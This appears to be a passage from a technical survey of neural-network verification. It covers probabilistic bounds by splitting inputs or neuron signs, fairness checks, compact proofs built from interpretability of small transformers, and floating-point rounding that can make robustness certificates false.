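Dividing the inputs into boxes can tighten a single bound for the whole distribution. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, start with one box that contains every input. They set the lower and upper bounds on the probability of a positive margin to $\ell = 0$ and $u = 1$. Their program repeatedly takes the undecided boxes with the highest probability and bounds the margin on each. If the margin is positive throughout a box, the program adds the box's probability to $\ell$. If the margin is negative throughout,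 it subtracts that probability from $u$. Otherwise it cuts the box in two and leaves both halves undecided. The bounds are valid whenever the user stops the program.

Boxes work well here because their probability is easy to calculate under many distributions. If the inputs are independent, a box's probability is the product of the probabilities that each input falls within its side of the box. Correlated normal inputs don't allow this directly, but the program can write them as a linear function of independent normal inputs and add that function to the network as an extra first layer.

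For the two-input network, the initial boxes are the four quadrants of the square. In the upper left quadrant, the margin is at least 0.5. In the upper right, linear relaxation gives $m \ge 0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$, which is positive except at the corner $(0,0)$, a point of probability zero. The two lower quadrants contain both right and wrong answers, so they remain undecided. The bounds are therefore $\ell = 0.5$ and $u = 1$. Cutting each lower quadrant into four gives eight smaller squares, of which three are safe, two fail completely and three are undecided. This tightens the bounds to $\ell = 0.6875$ and $u = 0.875$.

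The bounds never meet exactly, however small the boxes become, because part of the boundary between right and wrong answers is diagonal and always passes through some of them. Boetius and colleagues prove that their method is complete as long as the true probability differs from the threshold and the margin is exactly zero with probability zero. For the two-input network, it would eventually prove $\eta = 0.789$ but could run forever on $\eta = 101/128$, which is the true probability. Marzari and colleagues get exact counts from a similar splitting procedure because they work on a finite grid, where a box eventually shrinks to a single point.

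The number of inputs severely limits the method. In $n$ dimensions, halving the sides of the boxes roughly halves the undecided probability, but it multiplies the number of boxes along the boundary by about $2^{n-1}$. That factor is 2 for two inputs, 16 for five, 256 for nine, and more than $10^{235}$ for an MNIST image. But if the margin stays above some positive constant everywhere, there is no boundary, and a finite number of boxes can prove that the failure rate is exactly zero, which sampling cannot do.

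Boetius and colleagues ran their experiments on an old desktop processor, and the bounds tightened quickly at first. For one ACAS Xu network with uniform inputs, the bounds on the failure rate were 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An earlier program took almost nine hours to compute the exact value, 1.43%. Network size affected the running time less than the number of inputs did. On a four-input problem, networks with up to 10,000 neurons took about as long as one with ten, though the larger networks had not learned a noticeably better function.

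### Splitting on the signs of neurons

Ordinary verifiers handle high-dimensional inputs by splitting on neurons instead of inputs, and Wang and Tsiotras apply this to probabilities in BaB-prob. Each branch fixes the signs of some neurons. Linear bounds on the margin then give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that an input belongs to the branch and the network is right on it. Adding these bounds over all branches gives $\ell$ and $u$. BaB-prob then splits the branch with the widest gap between its two bounds. This always ends because the two bounds are equal once every sign is fixed.

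In the two-input network, suppose the program splits on $x_1 - x_2$ first. The margin is at least 0.5 on the half of the square where this difference is negative. Where it is positive, replacing $h_1$ by its lower limit of 0 gives $m \ge 0.5 - (x_1 - x_2)$. This bound is positive on a strip of probability 0.219, so $\ell$ rises to 0.719. Splitting on $x_1 + x_2$ as well produces the four triangles from the first section and gives the exact probability, 101/128.

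| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| One linear bound in each direction | 0.333 | 0.958 |
| Four boxes | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| Sixteen boxes | 0.688 | 0.875 |
| One split on a neuron's sign | 0.719 | 0.958 |
| Splits on both signs | 0.789 | 0.789 |

The order of splitting matters more in larger networks. One version of BaB-prob works through the layers from first to last. The values entering the first unstable layer are exact linear functions of the inputs, so a split there determines exactly which inputs belong to each branch. This version did best on fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, which can have tens of thousands of neurons in a layer, a second version also estimates how much each split would improve the bound on the margin. On some problems it needed about a hundredth as many splits.

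### Where sampling comes back in

Each branch of BaB-prob is a region bounded by several slanted planes rather than a box, so its probability is difficult to calculate. Boetius and colleagues give this as a reason why splitting on neurons is hard to adapt to probabilities. For a normal distribution, a branch with $t$ splits depends on only $t+1$ linear combinations of the inputs, so the calculation stays manageable after a few splits. In general, however, computing the volume of a region bounded by planes is #P-hard.

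Wang and Tsiotras therefore estimate the probability of each branch from 100,000 random samples. Their proofs of soundness and completeness assume exact probabilities, so they apply to the algorithm but not to the program that produced the experimental results. The program's answers hold only with a stated confidence, which was above 99.99% for more than 99.5% of the problems it decided.

Even that figure is optimistic, because the confidence formula uses estimated probabilities instead of the true ones. The formula also treats the branches as fixed in advance, but the program keeps splitting until its estimates cross the threshold with enough confidence, so the real error probability can be higher than the stated one.

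Sampling also removes most of the reason for splitting. In these experiments, the question was whether the network gives the right answer with probability at least 95% under small normal noise around one input. Running the network on 100,000 noisy copies would answer this with 99.99% confidence unless the true probability was within about 0.7 percentage points of 95%. Wang and Tsiotras used a sampling tool to supply the correct answers when they checked their program on small networks. To offer something that sampling cannot, BaB-prob would have to compute the branch probabilities exactly or bound them with certainty.

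### Using samples only to choose the boxes

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, return to boxes but choose the cuts more carefully. Halving every box ignores where the boundary lies, so it can produce many small boxes where a few large ones would be enough.

Their program takes the undecided box with the highest probability, runs the network on sample points inside it, and tends to discard points whose outputs are far from the boundary. It then fits a regression tree to the remaining points. The tree repeatedly splits the box at the value of one input that best separates high outputs from low ones, so the final pieces are smaller boxes that roughly follow the boundary. The program uses CROWN to try to prove each piece entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and returns the undecided pieces to the list. These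 boxes are the "probabilistic hulls" of the title.

Sampling error does not weaken the guarantee. An unlucky sample leads to badly placed cuts and wider bounds, but a box counts towards $\ell$ or $u$ only after CROWN has proved it. For normally distributed inputs, the program calculates each box's probability from the error function, which is closely related to $\Phi$.

The table compares the three splitting methods. A gap is the difference $u - \ell$, and "decided" means that the program settled whether the probability was at least 95%. For BaB-prob, the table shows the better of its two versions, with the result for Boetius and colleagues' program in brackets.

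| Source | Problem | Inputs | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boetius and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 3 networks | 5 | 1 hour | gaps of 0.2 to 0.6 points |
| Boetius and colleagues | Fairness on census data | 1–8 | 1-hour limit | solved for up to 7 inputs |
| Wang and Tsiotras | ACAS Xu | 5 | 120-second limit | 48% decided (92%) |
| Wang and Tsiotras | safeNLP | 30 | 120-second limit | 99.8% decided (41.5%) |
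| Wang and Tsiotras | MNIST, ten layers of 1,024 neurons | 784 | 120-second limit | 57% decided (7%) |
| Wang and Tsiotras | CIFAR-10, four convolutional layers | 3,072 | 120-second limit | 33% decided (0%) |
| Li and colleagues | ACAS Xu, 9 networks | 5 | 47–386 seconds | gaps of 1.5 to 7.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | Rocket landing | 9 | 13–34 seconds | gaps of 8 to 65 points |

Splitting on inputs works better with about five inputs, and splitting on neurons works better with about 30 or more. However, the high-dimensional results rely on sampling. The largest problem in the table with a deterministic bound has nine inputs, and the bounds there were often too wide to be useful.

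Some of that width comes from the stopping rule. On the rocket problems, the program stops once every undecided box has a probability of 0.001 or less, but many small boxes can add up. A gap of 65 points means at least 650 boxes were still undecided. A longer run would narrow the gap, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that the number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

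They also report that basic branch and bound timed out after two hours on all nine ACAS Xu networks, and they list no bounds for it. This result may not carry over to the program of Boetius and colleagues, which chooses cuts by estimating how much each would help and whose bounds can be read off at any time. The basic version always cuts a box along its longest side. In a second comparison on ACAS Xu-like networks, with a limit of 30 minutes, the basic version did return bounds, with gaps of 1.5 to 23 points, compared with 1.4 to 7.8 for the regression trees.

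### Fairness over a model of a population

In fairness problems, the distribution describes a population and the network makes a decision about each person, such as whether to approve a loan. Boetius and colleagues verify a property called demographic parity, which compares the approval rates of two groups:

$$\frac{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{disadvantaged group})}{P(\text{approved} \mid \text{advantaged group})} \ge \gamma,$$

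where $\gamma$ is commonly 0.8. The program bounds the probabilities that make up this ratio and then bounds the ratio itself. For example, if the first rate lies between 40% and 42% and the second between 48% and 50%, the ratio lies between 0.80 and 0.875, which proves the property. If the bounds are too wide to decide, the program continues splitting.

A network that does not use the sensitive attribute meets Zhang and Sun's fairness requirement, but it can still violate demographic parity. It may approve one group less often if its other inputs, such as working hours, are distributed differently in the two groups.

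Whether a network satisfies demographic parity depends on how the population model relates the inputs to each other. The FairSquare benchmark, named after an earlier verifier, tests small networks with two or three inputs on three population models. One treats all variables as independent, and the other two link them with a Bayesian network, which builds a joint distribution from conditional probabilities. Under the independent model, any network that doesn't use a person's sex has equal approval rates for men and women, so the ratio of the rates is 1. The same network may fail demographic parity once the model links sex to the other variables. On the problems that both verifiers solved, the verifier by Boetius and colleagues took a median of 4 seconds, compared with 44 for FairSquare. It also solved four more problems than FairSquare within the 15-minute limit.

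They also built a harder benchmark from US census data, in which a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The number of inputs rises from one to eight. The variables are discrete, so one could in principle check every combination, but there are 38,000 combinations with four variables and 2.4 billion with eight. Checking them all was faster for up to three variables, and splitting was faster for four or more.

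The population model for this benchmark is a Bayesian network fitted to the census records, so it already contains sampling error before the proof begins. In the example above, if the model's approval rate for each group is off by up to two percentage points, the ratio could be as low as $0.38/0.52 \approx 0.73$, and the property would no longer be proved. With enough records, one could avoid fitting a model by running the neural network on the records themselves and applying a sampling bound to each group's approval rate.

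### Convenient distributions and real inputs

The methods in this section need a distribution whose probabilities are easy to calculate, so most of the experiments use uniform or normal inputs. A bound proved for such a distribution may not hold for the inputs a deployed network receives. This objection is decisive for images, since none of the image experiments above bounds a failure rate over photographs or handwriting in general.

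The objection is weaker for networks with a few physical inputs, but it still applies. The ACAS Xu network's 1.43% failure rate under the uniform distribution is the share of a box of flight states on which the network violates the property. Aircraft do not meet in uniformly random positions, so the rate in real encounters could be much higher or much lower. An engineer with a reliable model of encounters could use it instead of the uniform distribution, if the program can calculate the probability that the model assigns to a box.

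Splitting the input space also lets a user reuse the verifier's results when the distribution changes, because whether a box is safe does not depend on the distribution. The user keeps the list of decided boxes and recalculates their probabilities without running the verifier again. In the two-input network, the sixteen boxes give bounds of 0.6875 and 0.875 under the uniform distribution on the square. If the inputs come only from the lower half, three of the eight boxes there are safe and two fail, so the same proofs give bounds of 0.375 and 0.75, and the true probability is 0.578. If the new distribution puts much of its weight on undecided boxes, the bounds become wide and the verifier has to split those boxes further.

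## Proving accuracy bounds from an understanding of the weights

Splitting the input space becomes impractical at around nine inputs. Gross and colleagues avoid this by working out which algorithm a trained network uses and basing a proof on it. The network's inputs are finite sequences, not points in a continuous space. Their bounds hold for one fixed set of weights, unlike PAC-Bayes bounds, which hold for weights drawn at random.

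The networks are very small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each one takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and is meant to output the largest. The input distribution is uniform over all $64^4$ sequences, about 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues trained 151 such networks from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5% of the sequences.

### A program that never overstates the accuracy

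The theorems all have the same form. For a program $C$ that takes a network's weights and returns a number,

$$C(\mathcal{M}) \;\le\; P\big(\mathcal{M} \text{ names the largest number}\big) \quad \text{for every network } \mathcal{M} \text{ of this type.}$$

A full proof consists of this general inequality and the record of running $C$ on one network's weights. The record is by far the longer part, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the run. A proof is compact if this number is small.

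They wrote 102 such programs. The inequality concerns exact real numbers, and they leave the extra steps for rounded arithmetic to future work.

### How the networks find the largest number

Each network has a single layer, which consists only of attention. Attention is a mechanism that takes a weighted average over the positions in the sequence. Leaving out two small terms that depend on position, the score for answer $j$ on the sequence $t_1, \dots, t_4$ is

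$$s_j = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\, V(t_i, j) + D(t_4, j), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{a(t_i)}}{\sum_k e^{a(t_k)}}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the network's attention on position $i$. The table $V$ shows how much each attended number adds to each answer's score, and $D$ shows the direct effect of the last number. The attention score $a$ can also depend on the last number. All three tables can be computed by multiplying the network's weight matrices together.

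The tables show that the network attends to the largest number and copies it. The score $a(t)$ rises by about 1.24 each time $t$ rises by 1, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. In the sequence 20, 57, 60, 3, nearly 98% of the attention goes to the 60. The largest entry in each row of $V$ is usually on the diagonal, so attending to 60 mostly raises the score for the answer 60. Copying is unreliable only for numbers up to about 6, and all four numbers are that small in only one sequence in 7,000.

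Researchers usually test such an explanation by removing whatever it leaves out and checking that the network still works. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent part of attention to zero, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. A proof must also account for the removed part, because the real network still contains it. The program therefore assumes that every unexplained part takes the values that would lower accuracy the most.

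### From 16.8 million sequences to 179,000 cases

The brute-force program runs the network on every sequence. A much shorter program exploits the fact that attention is an average. Let $M$ be the largest number in the sequence. The network prefers $M$ to a wrong answer $j$ if $s_j - s_M$ is negative. Multiplying this difference by the positive number $\sum_k e^{a(t_k)}$ doesn't change its sign, so the condition becomes

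$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} e^{a(t_i)} \big[ V(t_i, j) - V(t_i, M) + D(t_4, j) - D(t_4, M) \big] < 0.$$

Each position now contributes a separate term to the sum. If the last number and every copy of $M$ stay fixed, filling every other position with whichever of the remaining numbers contributes most cannot decrease the sum. So if the network is right on each sequence made this way, it is also right on the original. Such a sequence contains at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Gross and colleagues call it "pure" and describe the reasoning as a convexity argument. In their full version, they also include the position terms, set to their worst values.

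For example, suppose the largest number is 50, occurring once, and the last number is 10. The other two positions can each hold any of the 50 numbers below 50. If 47 of these numbers pass when each fills both positions, the program proves that the network is right on $47^2 = 2{,}209$ of the 2,500 combinations. It counts the rest as errors, although the network may get many of them right.

Ignoring order leaves about 179,000 pure cases. The program also computes the tables once and reuses them, so each case takes little work. Altogether, the number of operations falls from about $2^{47}$ to $2^{25}$, a factor of four million. The average proved accuracy is 95.3%. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens, here 64.

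The same program handles longer sequences. For networks that pick the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic program took less than two minutes and proved accuracy bounds averaging 88.4%.

### Shorter proofs and weaker bounds

An even shorter program has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers. The sub-cubic programs group together all numbers that are at least some gap $g$ below the largest, and use the worst case for the whole group.

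In one network that Gross and colleagues examined closely, attending to the largest number usually puts the right answer at least 7 points ahead. Attending to another number can favour a wrong answer by about 43 points. A number just below the largest gets about a third as much attention, so it can contribute about 13 points towards a wrong answer and outweigh the lead. A number three below the largest can contribute only about 1.1. A gap of between 1 and 5 is typically enough to preserve the lead, and the proof gives up on sequences with smaller gaps, which are about 7% of the total.

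The program also loses accuracy when it bounds two related quantities separately. For example, if $y$ runs from 0 to 63, the sum of $y$ and $-y$ is always 0, but their separate minimums add up to $-63$. The program reduces this loss by moving the average part of one quantity into the other before taking minimums. Without this step, the average bound drops from 70.2% to 34.9%.

Another saving comes from simplifying the attention table, which has a row for each possible last number and a column for each number attended to. Large numbers get more attention whatever the last number is, so the rows are almost identical. A rank-one table, in which every row is a multiple of a single row, therefore approximates the table well. The program computes exactly with the rank-one table and bounds the remaining error.

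The table gives averages over the 151 networks, with standard deviations across networks. "Free numbers" is a rough count of the values needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure hold. For brute force, the count is $2^{30}$, one score for each of 64 answers on each sequence.

| Proof | Proved accuracy | Operations | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% ± 0.15 | $2^{47}$ | $2^{30}$ |
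| Cubic | 95.3% ± 0.9 | $2^{25}$ | $2^{14}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% ± 3.3 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |
| Rank-one attention table | 67.5% ± 3.5 | $2^{22}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| Attention matrices never multiplied out | 31.6% ± 3.7 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{12}$ |
| The same, with a simplified direct path | 28.3% ± 3.6 | $2^{21}$ | $2^{13}$ |

The last two programs take about as many operations as the sub-cubic one and prove much weaker accuracy bounds, but their work on the attention table would grow more slowly in a larger network. All the programs still multiply out the copying table $V$, which Gross and colleagues found no way to avoid. They link this to not understanding how the network's matrices produce the copying, although they know that the network copies.

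The table also shows that proofs using more of the explanation give weaker bounds, because the explanation shortens the proof but is only approximately true. Among proofs of the same kind, networks that fit the explanation better have tighter bounds, though the effect is modest. For one group of proofs, the ratio of the attention table's largest component to its second largest accounts for 41% of the variation between networks.

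These bounds on the error rate are also loose, since the cubic proof allows an average error of 4.7% while the true average is 0.08%. Someone who ran a typical network on 10,000 random sequences would see about eight errors, and could claim with 99% confidence that the accuracy is at least 99.8%. Unlike that estimate, the proof has no risk of sampling error, and its bound for each group of sequences remains valid if the distribution changes, so a user can reweight the groups, as with the boxes in the previous section.

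### Errors that cancel in the network but add up in the proof

Gross and colleagues see the parts of the weights that look like random noise as the main obstacle to compact proofs. For example, suppose a network has four linear layers, each with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, and every weight is $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with a random sign. Each value entering the first layer has an error of at most 0.001.

If all 100 errors have the most harmful signs, a layer can multiply the largest error by $100 \times 0.1 = 10$. A proof that applies this limit to one layer at a time gives a bound of $0.001 \times 10^4 = 10$ after four layers. But the errors mostly cancel, and a sum of 100 such terms is typically $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$ times the size of one error. The typical error after four layers is therefore still about 0.001.

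Multiplying the four matrices together would show that even the worst input errors grow only about tenfold, to roughly 0.01, because the errors leaving each layer don't have the signs that are worst for the next. However, a compact proof is meant to avoid this multiplication. Interval propagation on the two-input network gives a loose bound for a similar reason, since it combines values of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that never occur together.

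The same thing happens in the real networks. The attention table is the product of four matrices. For one network, Gross and colleagues removed the main components from each matrix and measured how much the remaining noise could change the difference between two attention scores. On their scale, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7.

| How the noise is bounded | Largest possible effect |
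|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 |
| Multiply the most by which each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 |
| Combine the largest row differences, one matrix at a time | 97 |
| Multiply the overall sizes (Frobenius norms) of the matrices | 2,732 |

The true effect is too small to reverse the order of two neighbouring numbers. With a bound of 97, the proof can establish which of two numbers gets more attention only if they are at least 14 apart. With a bound of 2,732, it can't do so even for 0 and 63. Using the bound of 97 lowered the proved accuracy of the same network from 64% to 29%.

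Gross and colleagues suspect that the noise often has no undiscovered structure that a better explanation could use, and that no short argument exists for why the errors cancel.

### Networks that combine permutations

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a type of network whose workings researchers had disagreed about. The network receives two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

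According to their explanation, the neurons form groups based on small sets of vectors. One set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each permutation only reorders them. In an idealised network built exactly this way, an answer's score depends only on how it differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for all 14,400 pairs of inputs and a single run is enough to find it.

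The program constructs this idealised network from the real weights. For each pair of inputs, it bounds how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. If this bound is smaller than the margin, the real network must be right on that pair.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks and confirmed by brute force that all were perfectly accurate. This took 2.2 seconds per network, while the compact proof took 0.75 seconds. The compact proof gave a lower bound on accuracy of at least 95% for 45 networks and close to 0% for about half. After inspecting the weights, they found that their explanation fit only 55 of the networks, for which the average bound was 91.7%.

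Wu and colleagues also turned a rival explanation into a proof, namely that each neuron responds identically to all the permutations in certain groups. This proof gave a bound of 0% for every network. They don't treat that as a refutation, because a poor translation of the informal explanation into a proof could also produce a vacuous bound. A vacuous bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, whereas a tight bound is strong evidence for one. The brute-force results show that a vacuous bound is also no evidence that the network is inaccurate.

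### Building the explanation automatically

In both studies, researchers worked out the explanation by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to automate this step with a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the activity in many layers of a model using a single list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A general procedure for turning a crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model for which someone can train a crosscoder.

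The proof follows the difference between the model's actual activity and the crosscoder's description of it. If $\varepsilon_l$ bounds this difference at layer $l$, then

$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\, \varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l,$$

where $K_l$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant and $\delta_l$ is the new error that arises there. If every $K_l$ is 2 and every $\delta_l$ is 1, the bound grows from 1 to 15 in four layers. This is the same compounding as before.

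The experiments used a model with 33 million parameters that writes simple children's stories. The bounds were vacuous for the whole model but not for a single layer of neurons. Much of $\delta_l$ comes from several features affecting one neuron at once, so the researchers trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions. This raised the strongest feature's average share of the input to a neuron from 30% to 60% with almost no loss in the accuracy of the description. Raising it to 80% increased the description's error by about 20%.

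The penalty makes the description easier to use in a proof, but the description must also be accurate. When the researchers replaced a layer's activity with the crosscoder's version, this preserved over 90% of the layer's contribution for the first layer and 13% for the last.

One could also change the model to fit the explanation better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite a forthcoming paper by Jaburi, Mehta, Noubir and Gross on fine-tuning networks to match their interpretation. The idea resembles certified training, which changes the weights until a simple bound becomes tight. As in certified training, the guarantee would cover only the changed network, and users would have to check how much accuracy it had lost.

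### Estimates that give up proof

The Alignment Research Center supported the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable in the long run. It wants to replace proofs with another kind of mathematical explanation that still uses the network's structure to predict its behaviour. Gross and colleagues also suggest moving from worst-case assumptions to estimates of the typical case, and cite *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022).

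The presumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a connection between them. Under this presumption, the errors in the example with four random layers should mostly cancel, giving a typical final error of about 0.001. This estimate takes only a few operations and is roughly right, whereas the layer-by-layer bound is about 10,000 times too large.

In the two-input network, with inputs distributed uniformly on the square, $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each 0 with probability 1/2 and have density $(2-h)/4$ between 0 and 2. Treating them as independent gives an estimate of 0.802 for the probability that the network is right. The true probability is 0.789, so the estimate is close but too high to be a valid lower bound. The error arises because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are slightly negatively correlated. Someone who noticed this could correct the estimate, but the method doesn't guarantee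 that the important correlations have been found.

Such an estimate is weaker than a sampled bound in that it has neither certainty nor a confidence level. It would be most useful where sampling doesn't work, for instance when failures are too rare to appear in any feasible sample. But a rare failure may depend on an unusual combination of conditions. If so, treating the conditions as independent could make the estimated failure rate far too low, and the network would look safer than it is.

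### Whether compact proofs can leave toy tasks

The results on sequences of 20 numbers are the best evidence that the approach can scale. There are $2^{120}$ such sequences, far too many for brute force, and the program didn't need a new explanation for each network. However, these networks still have one layer and perform the same simple task, so the longer input adds cases for the proof to cover but no layers through which errors can compound.

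*Interactions between crosscoder features* identifies writing each proof by hand as the main obstacle to handling larger models. Automation would remove that obstacle, but the vacuous bounds on the story-writing model suggest that errors would still compound. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to judge explanations, but they also describe scaling them to much larger models as an open problem.

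Realistic tasks are also harder to specify. "Name the largest number" has a definite right answer for every input, and its uniform input distribution is easy to state. Neither is true of writing stories. The crosscoder proof is instead meant to bound the model's loss on its training data. Running the model on every training example would give that loss exactly, so even a successful compact proof would save computation without covering any new inputs.

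For now, the method works better for testing explanations than for producing guarantees. Brute force had already certified all 100 permutation networks in under four minutes, but only the compact proofs showed that the explanation failed for nearly half of them.

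## Checking that a certificate holds for the deployed network

Most of the proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic, but the deployed program rounds nearly every result, so the conclusion of a correct proof can still be false for that program. The software that produced the proof may also contain bugs, and then the certificate can be false even in exact arithmetic.

### Rounding and the order of addition

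Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, as a fixed number of significant binary digits and an exponent. Single precision keeps 24 significant digits and double precision keeps 53. After each operation, the computer rounds the exact result to a number that the format can store. Between $2^{53}$ and $2^{54}$, double precision has room only for even whole numbers, so $2^{53} + 1$ rounds back to $2^{53}$. Adding the same four numbers in two different orders then gives two different answers:

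$$\big((1 + 1) + 2^{53}\big) - 2^{53} = 2, \qquad \big((2^{53} + 1) + 1\big) - 2^{53} = 0.$$

Each neuron adds up many products, and the software adds them in whichever order is fastest. That order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. It can also change between runs on one machine, which *TAO* (2025) attributes to parallel sums, merged operations and scheduling. Lower precision makes each rounding error larger, and half precision keeps only 11 significant binary digits.

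The two-input network shows how a certificate fails. In exact arithmetic, the network classifies every input in the ball around $(0.5, 0.5)$ correctly for any radius below 0.75. Suppose the radius is $0.75 - 2^{-26}$, about $1.5 \times 10^{-8}$ below that limit. The input $(0.5, -0.25 + 2^{-26})$ is on the edge of the ball and has an exact margin of $2^{-25}$, so it should be classified correctly. In single precision, however, $x_1 + x_2$ rounds to 0.25 and $x_1 - x_2$ rounds to 0.75, so the program computes a margin of $0.25 - 0.75 + 0.5 = 0$. If ties count as errors, the program misclassifies the input. A double-precision program computes the exact margin and classifies the input correctly.

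Errors of this size hardly affect a distributional bound. In single precision, they can change the answer only where the margin is within about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ of zero. That region covers less than a millionth of the square, so the accuracy is still 78.9%. The errors matter more for a claim about every input in a ball, because one counterexample makes it false.

### False certificates for trained networks

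Jia and Rinard (2020) gave an early demonstration in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. They trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR-10. For each network, they picked 32 test images that the exact verifier MIPVerify had certified. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify could only just certify it, found the worst input in the ball around it, and made tiny random changes to that input. They then ran the changed inputs through five implementations of the network's convolutional layers, all from the software library PyTorch.

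In 82 of the 320 cases, the program misclassified an input that MIPVerify had ruled out as a counterexample. A fast convolution method with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of them. Looser verifiers have some accidental protection. CROWN, for example, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. However, Jia and Rinard built a network for which CROWN issued a false certificate.

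Jia and Rinard argue that no fixed safety margin is enough for every network, because the size of the rounding error depends on the weights. They therefore reject the approach of verifying a radius of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether Lipschitz certificates hold when networks run in floating-point arithmetic. On three unmodified image networks, a search found false certificates at radii between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. At the radii used in practice, 0.141 to 0.3, a search around ordinary test images found none. Murray then altered the weights so that the networks computed with very large values that cancel in exact arithmetic. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, but the search now found false certificates at the usual radii for 24 MNIST images, 204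 Fashion-MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images.

Rounding is probably a minor concern for someone who trained the network and has comfortable margins, but it is a serious one for someone who downloaded the weights from a stranger and relies on a certificate to decide whether to trust them.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World*, by Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, distinguishes two meanings of "sound". A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce.

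Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness by rounding outward, that is, rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. This accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors, but not for those of a program that adds in a different order. For the four numbers above, a verifier that starts with $1 + 1$ never has to round, so it returns the interval $[2, 2]$. This interval contains the exact sum but not the 0 that the other order produces. A verifier that starts with $2^{53} + 1$ returns $[0, 4]$, which contains both results. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding an order whose interval contains the results of all other orders is NP-hard in general.

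They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations: MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono. They modified an MNIST network by adding a few neurons whose outputs depend on the precision of the arithmetic or the order of addition. The network is 98.11% accurate in environments where these neurons have no effect, but only 0.11% accurate where they change its answers. A practically sound verifier would certify none of the 100 images used in the tests.

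| What the added neurons respond to | Environments where accuracy collapsed | Configurations that issued false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | the targeted precision | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy for verifiers | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

The precision result is the strongest evidence because both the collapse and the false certificates occurred. In the last row, the certificates are false only for orders of addition that none of the eight environments used. Even a small change in deployment can matter. In the easy case, with PyTorch on one graphics processor, the network's accuracy was 0.11% when it classified images one at a time and 98.11% in batches of ten.

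Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier, and they expect that one would need strong assumptions about the environment. If the program always adds numbers in the same known order, bound propagation is practically sound as long as it follows that order and accounts for the program's precision and rounding rules.

### What the competitions count as an error

The same problem arose unintentionally in the 2025 verification competition. Kaulen and colleagues report that some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another, which the organisers had not noticed in earlier years. The organisers scored the regular track twice, once accepting a counterexample only if it violated the property exactly in their own environment, and once allowing a tolerance of one millionth.

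| Tool | Errors, no tolerance | Errors, tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

An error here is a wrong answer or a claimed violation without a valid counterexample. The error counts rise because, under the tolerance, an input with a small enough positive margin counts as a counterexample. In the two-input network, the ball of radius $0.75 - 10^{-7}$ around $(0.5, 0.5)$ has a minimum margin of $2 \times 10^{-7}$. The certificate for this ball is true, but it counts as an error because the input with that margin is an acceptable counterexample.

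The published totals fit this explanation. No tool's number of credited counterexamples changed between the two scorings, and each tool's credited proofs fell by exactly as much as its errors rose. The 433 additional errors are therefore not evidence of 433 false proofs. SobolBox accounts for 382 of them. It is a special case because it estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its "proved" answers as unsound.

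Ladner and colleagues changed the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must now satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers run the network on it using a fixed software version and an ordinary processor. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of $10^{-4}$, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the counterexample cannot overturn another tool's proof. This prevents correct proofs from being counted as errors because of the tolerance. The organisers' run still involves rounding, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on the chosen software.

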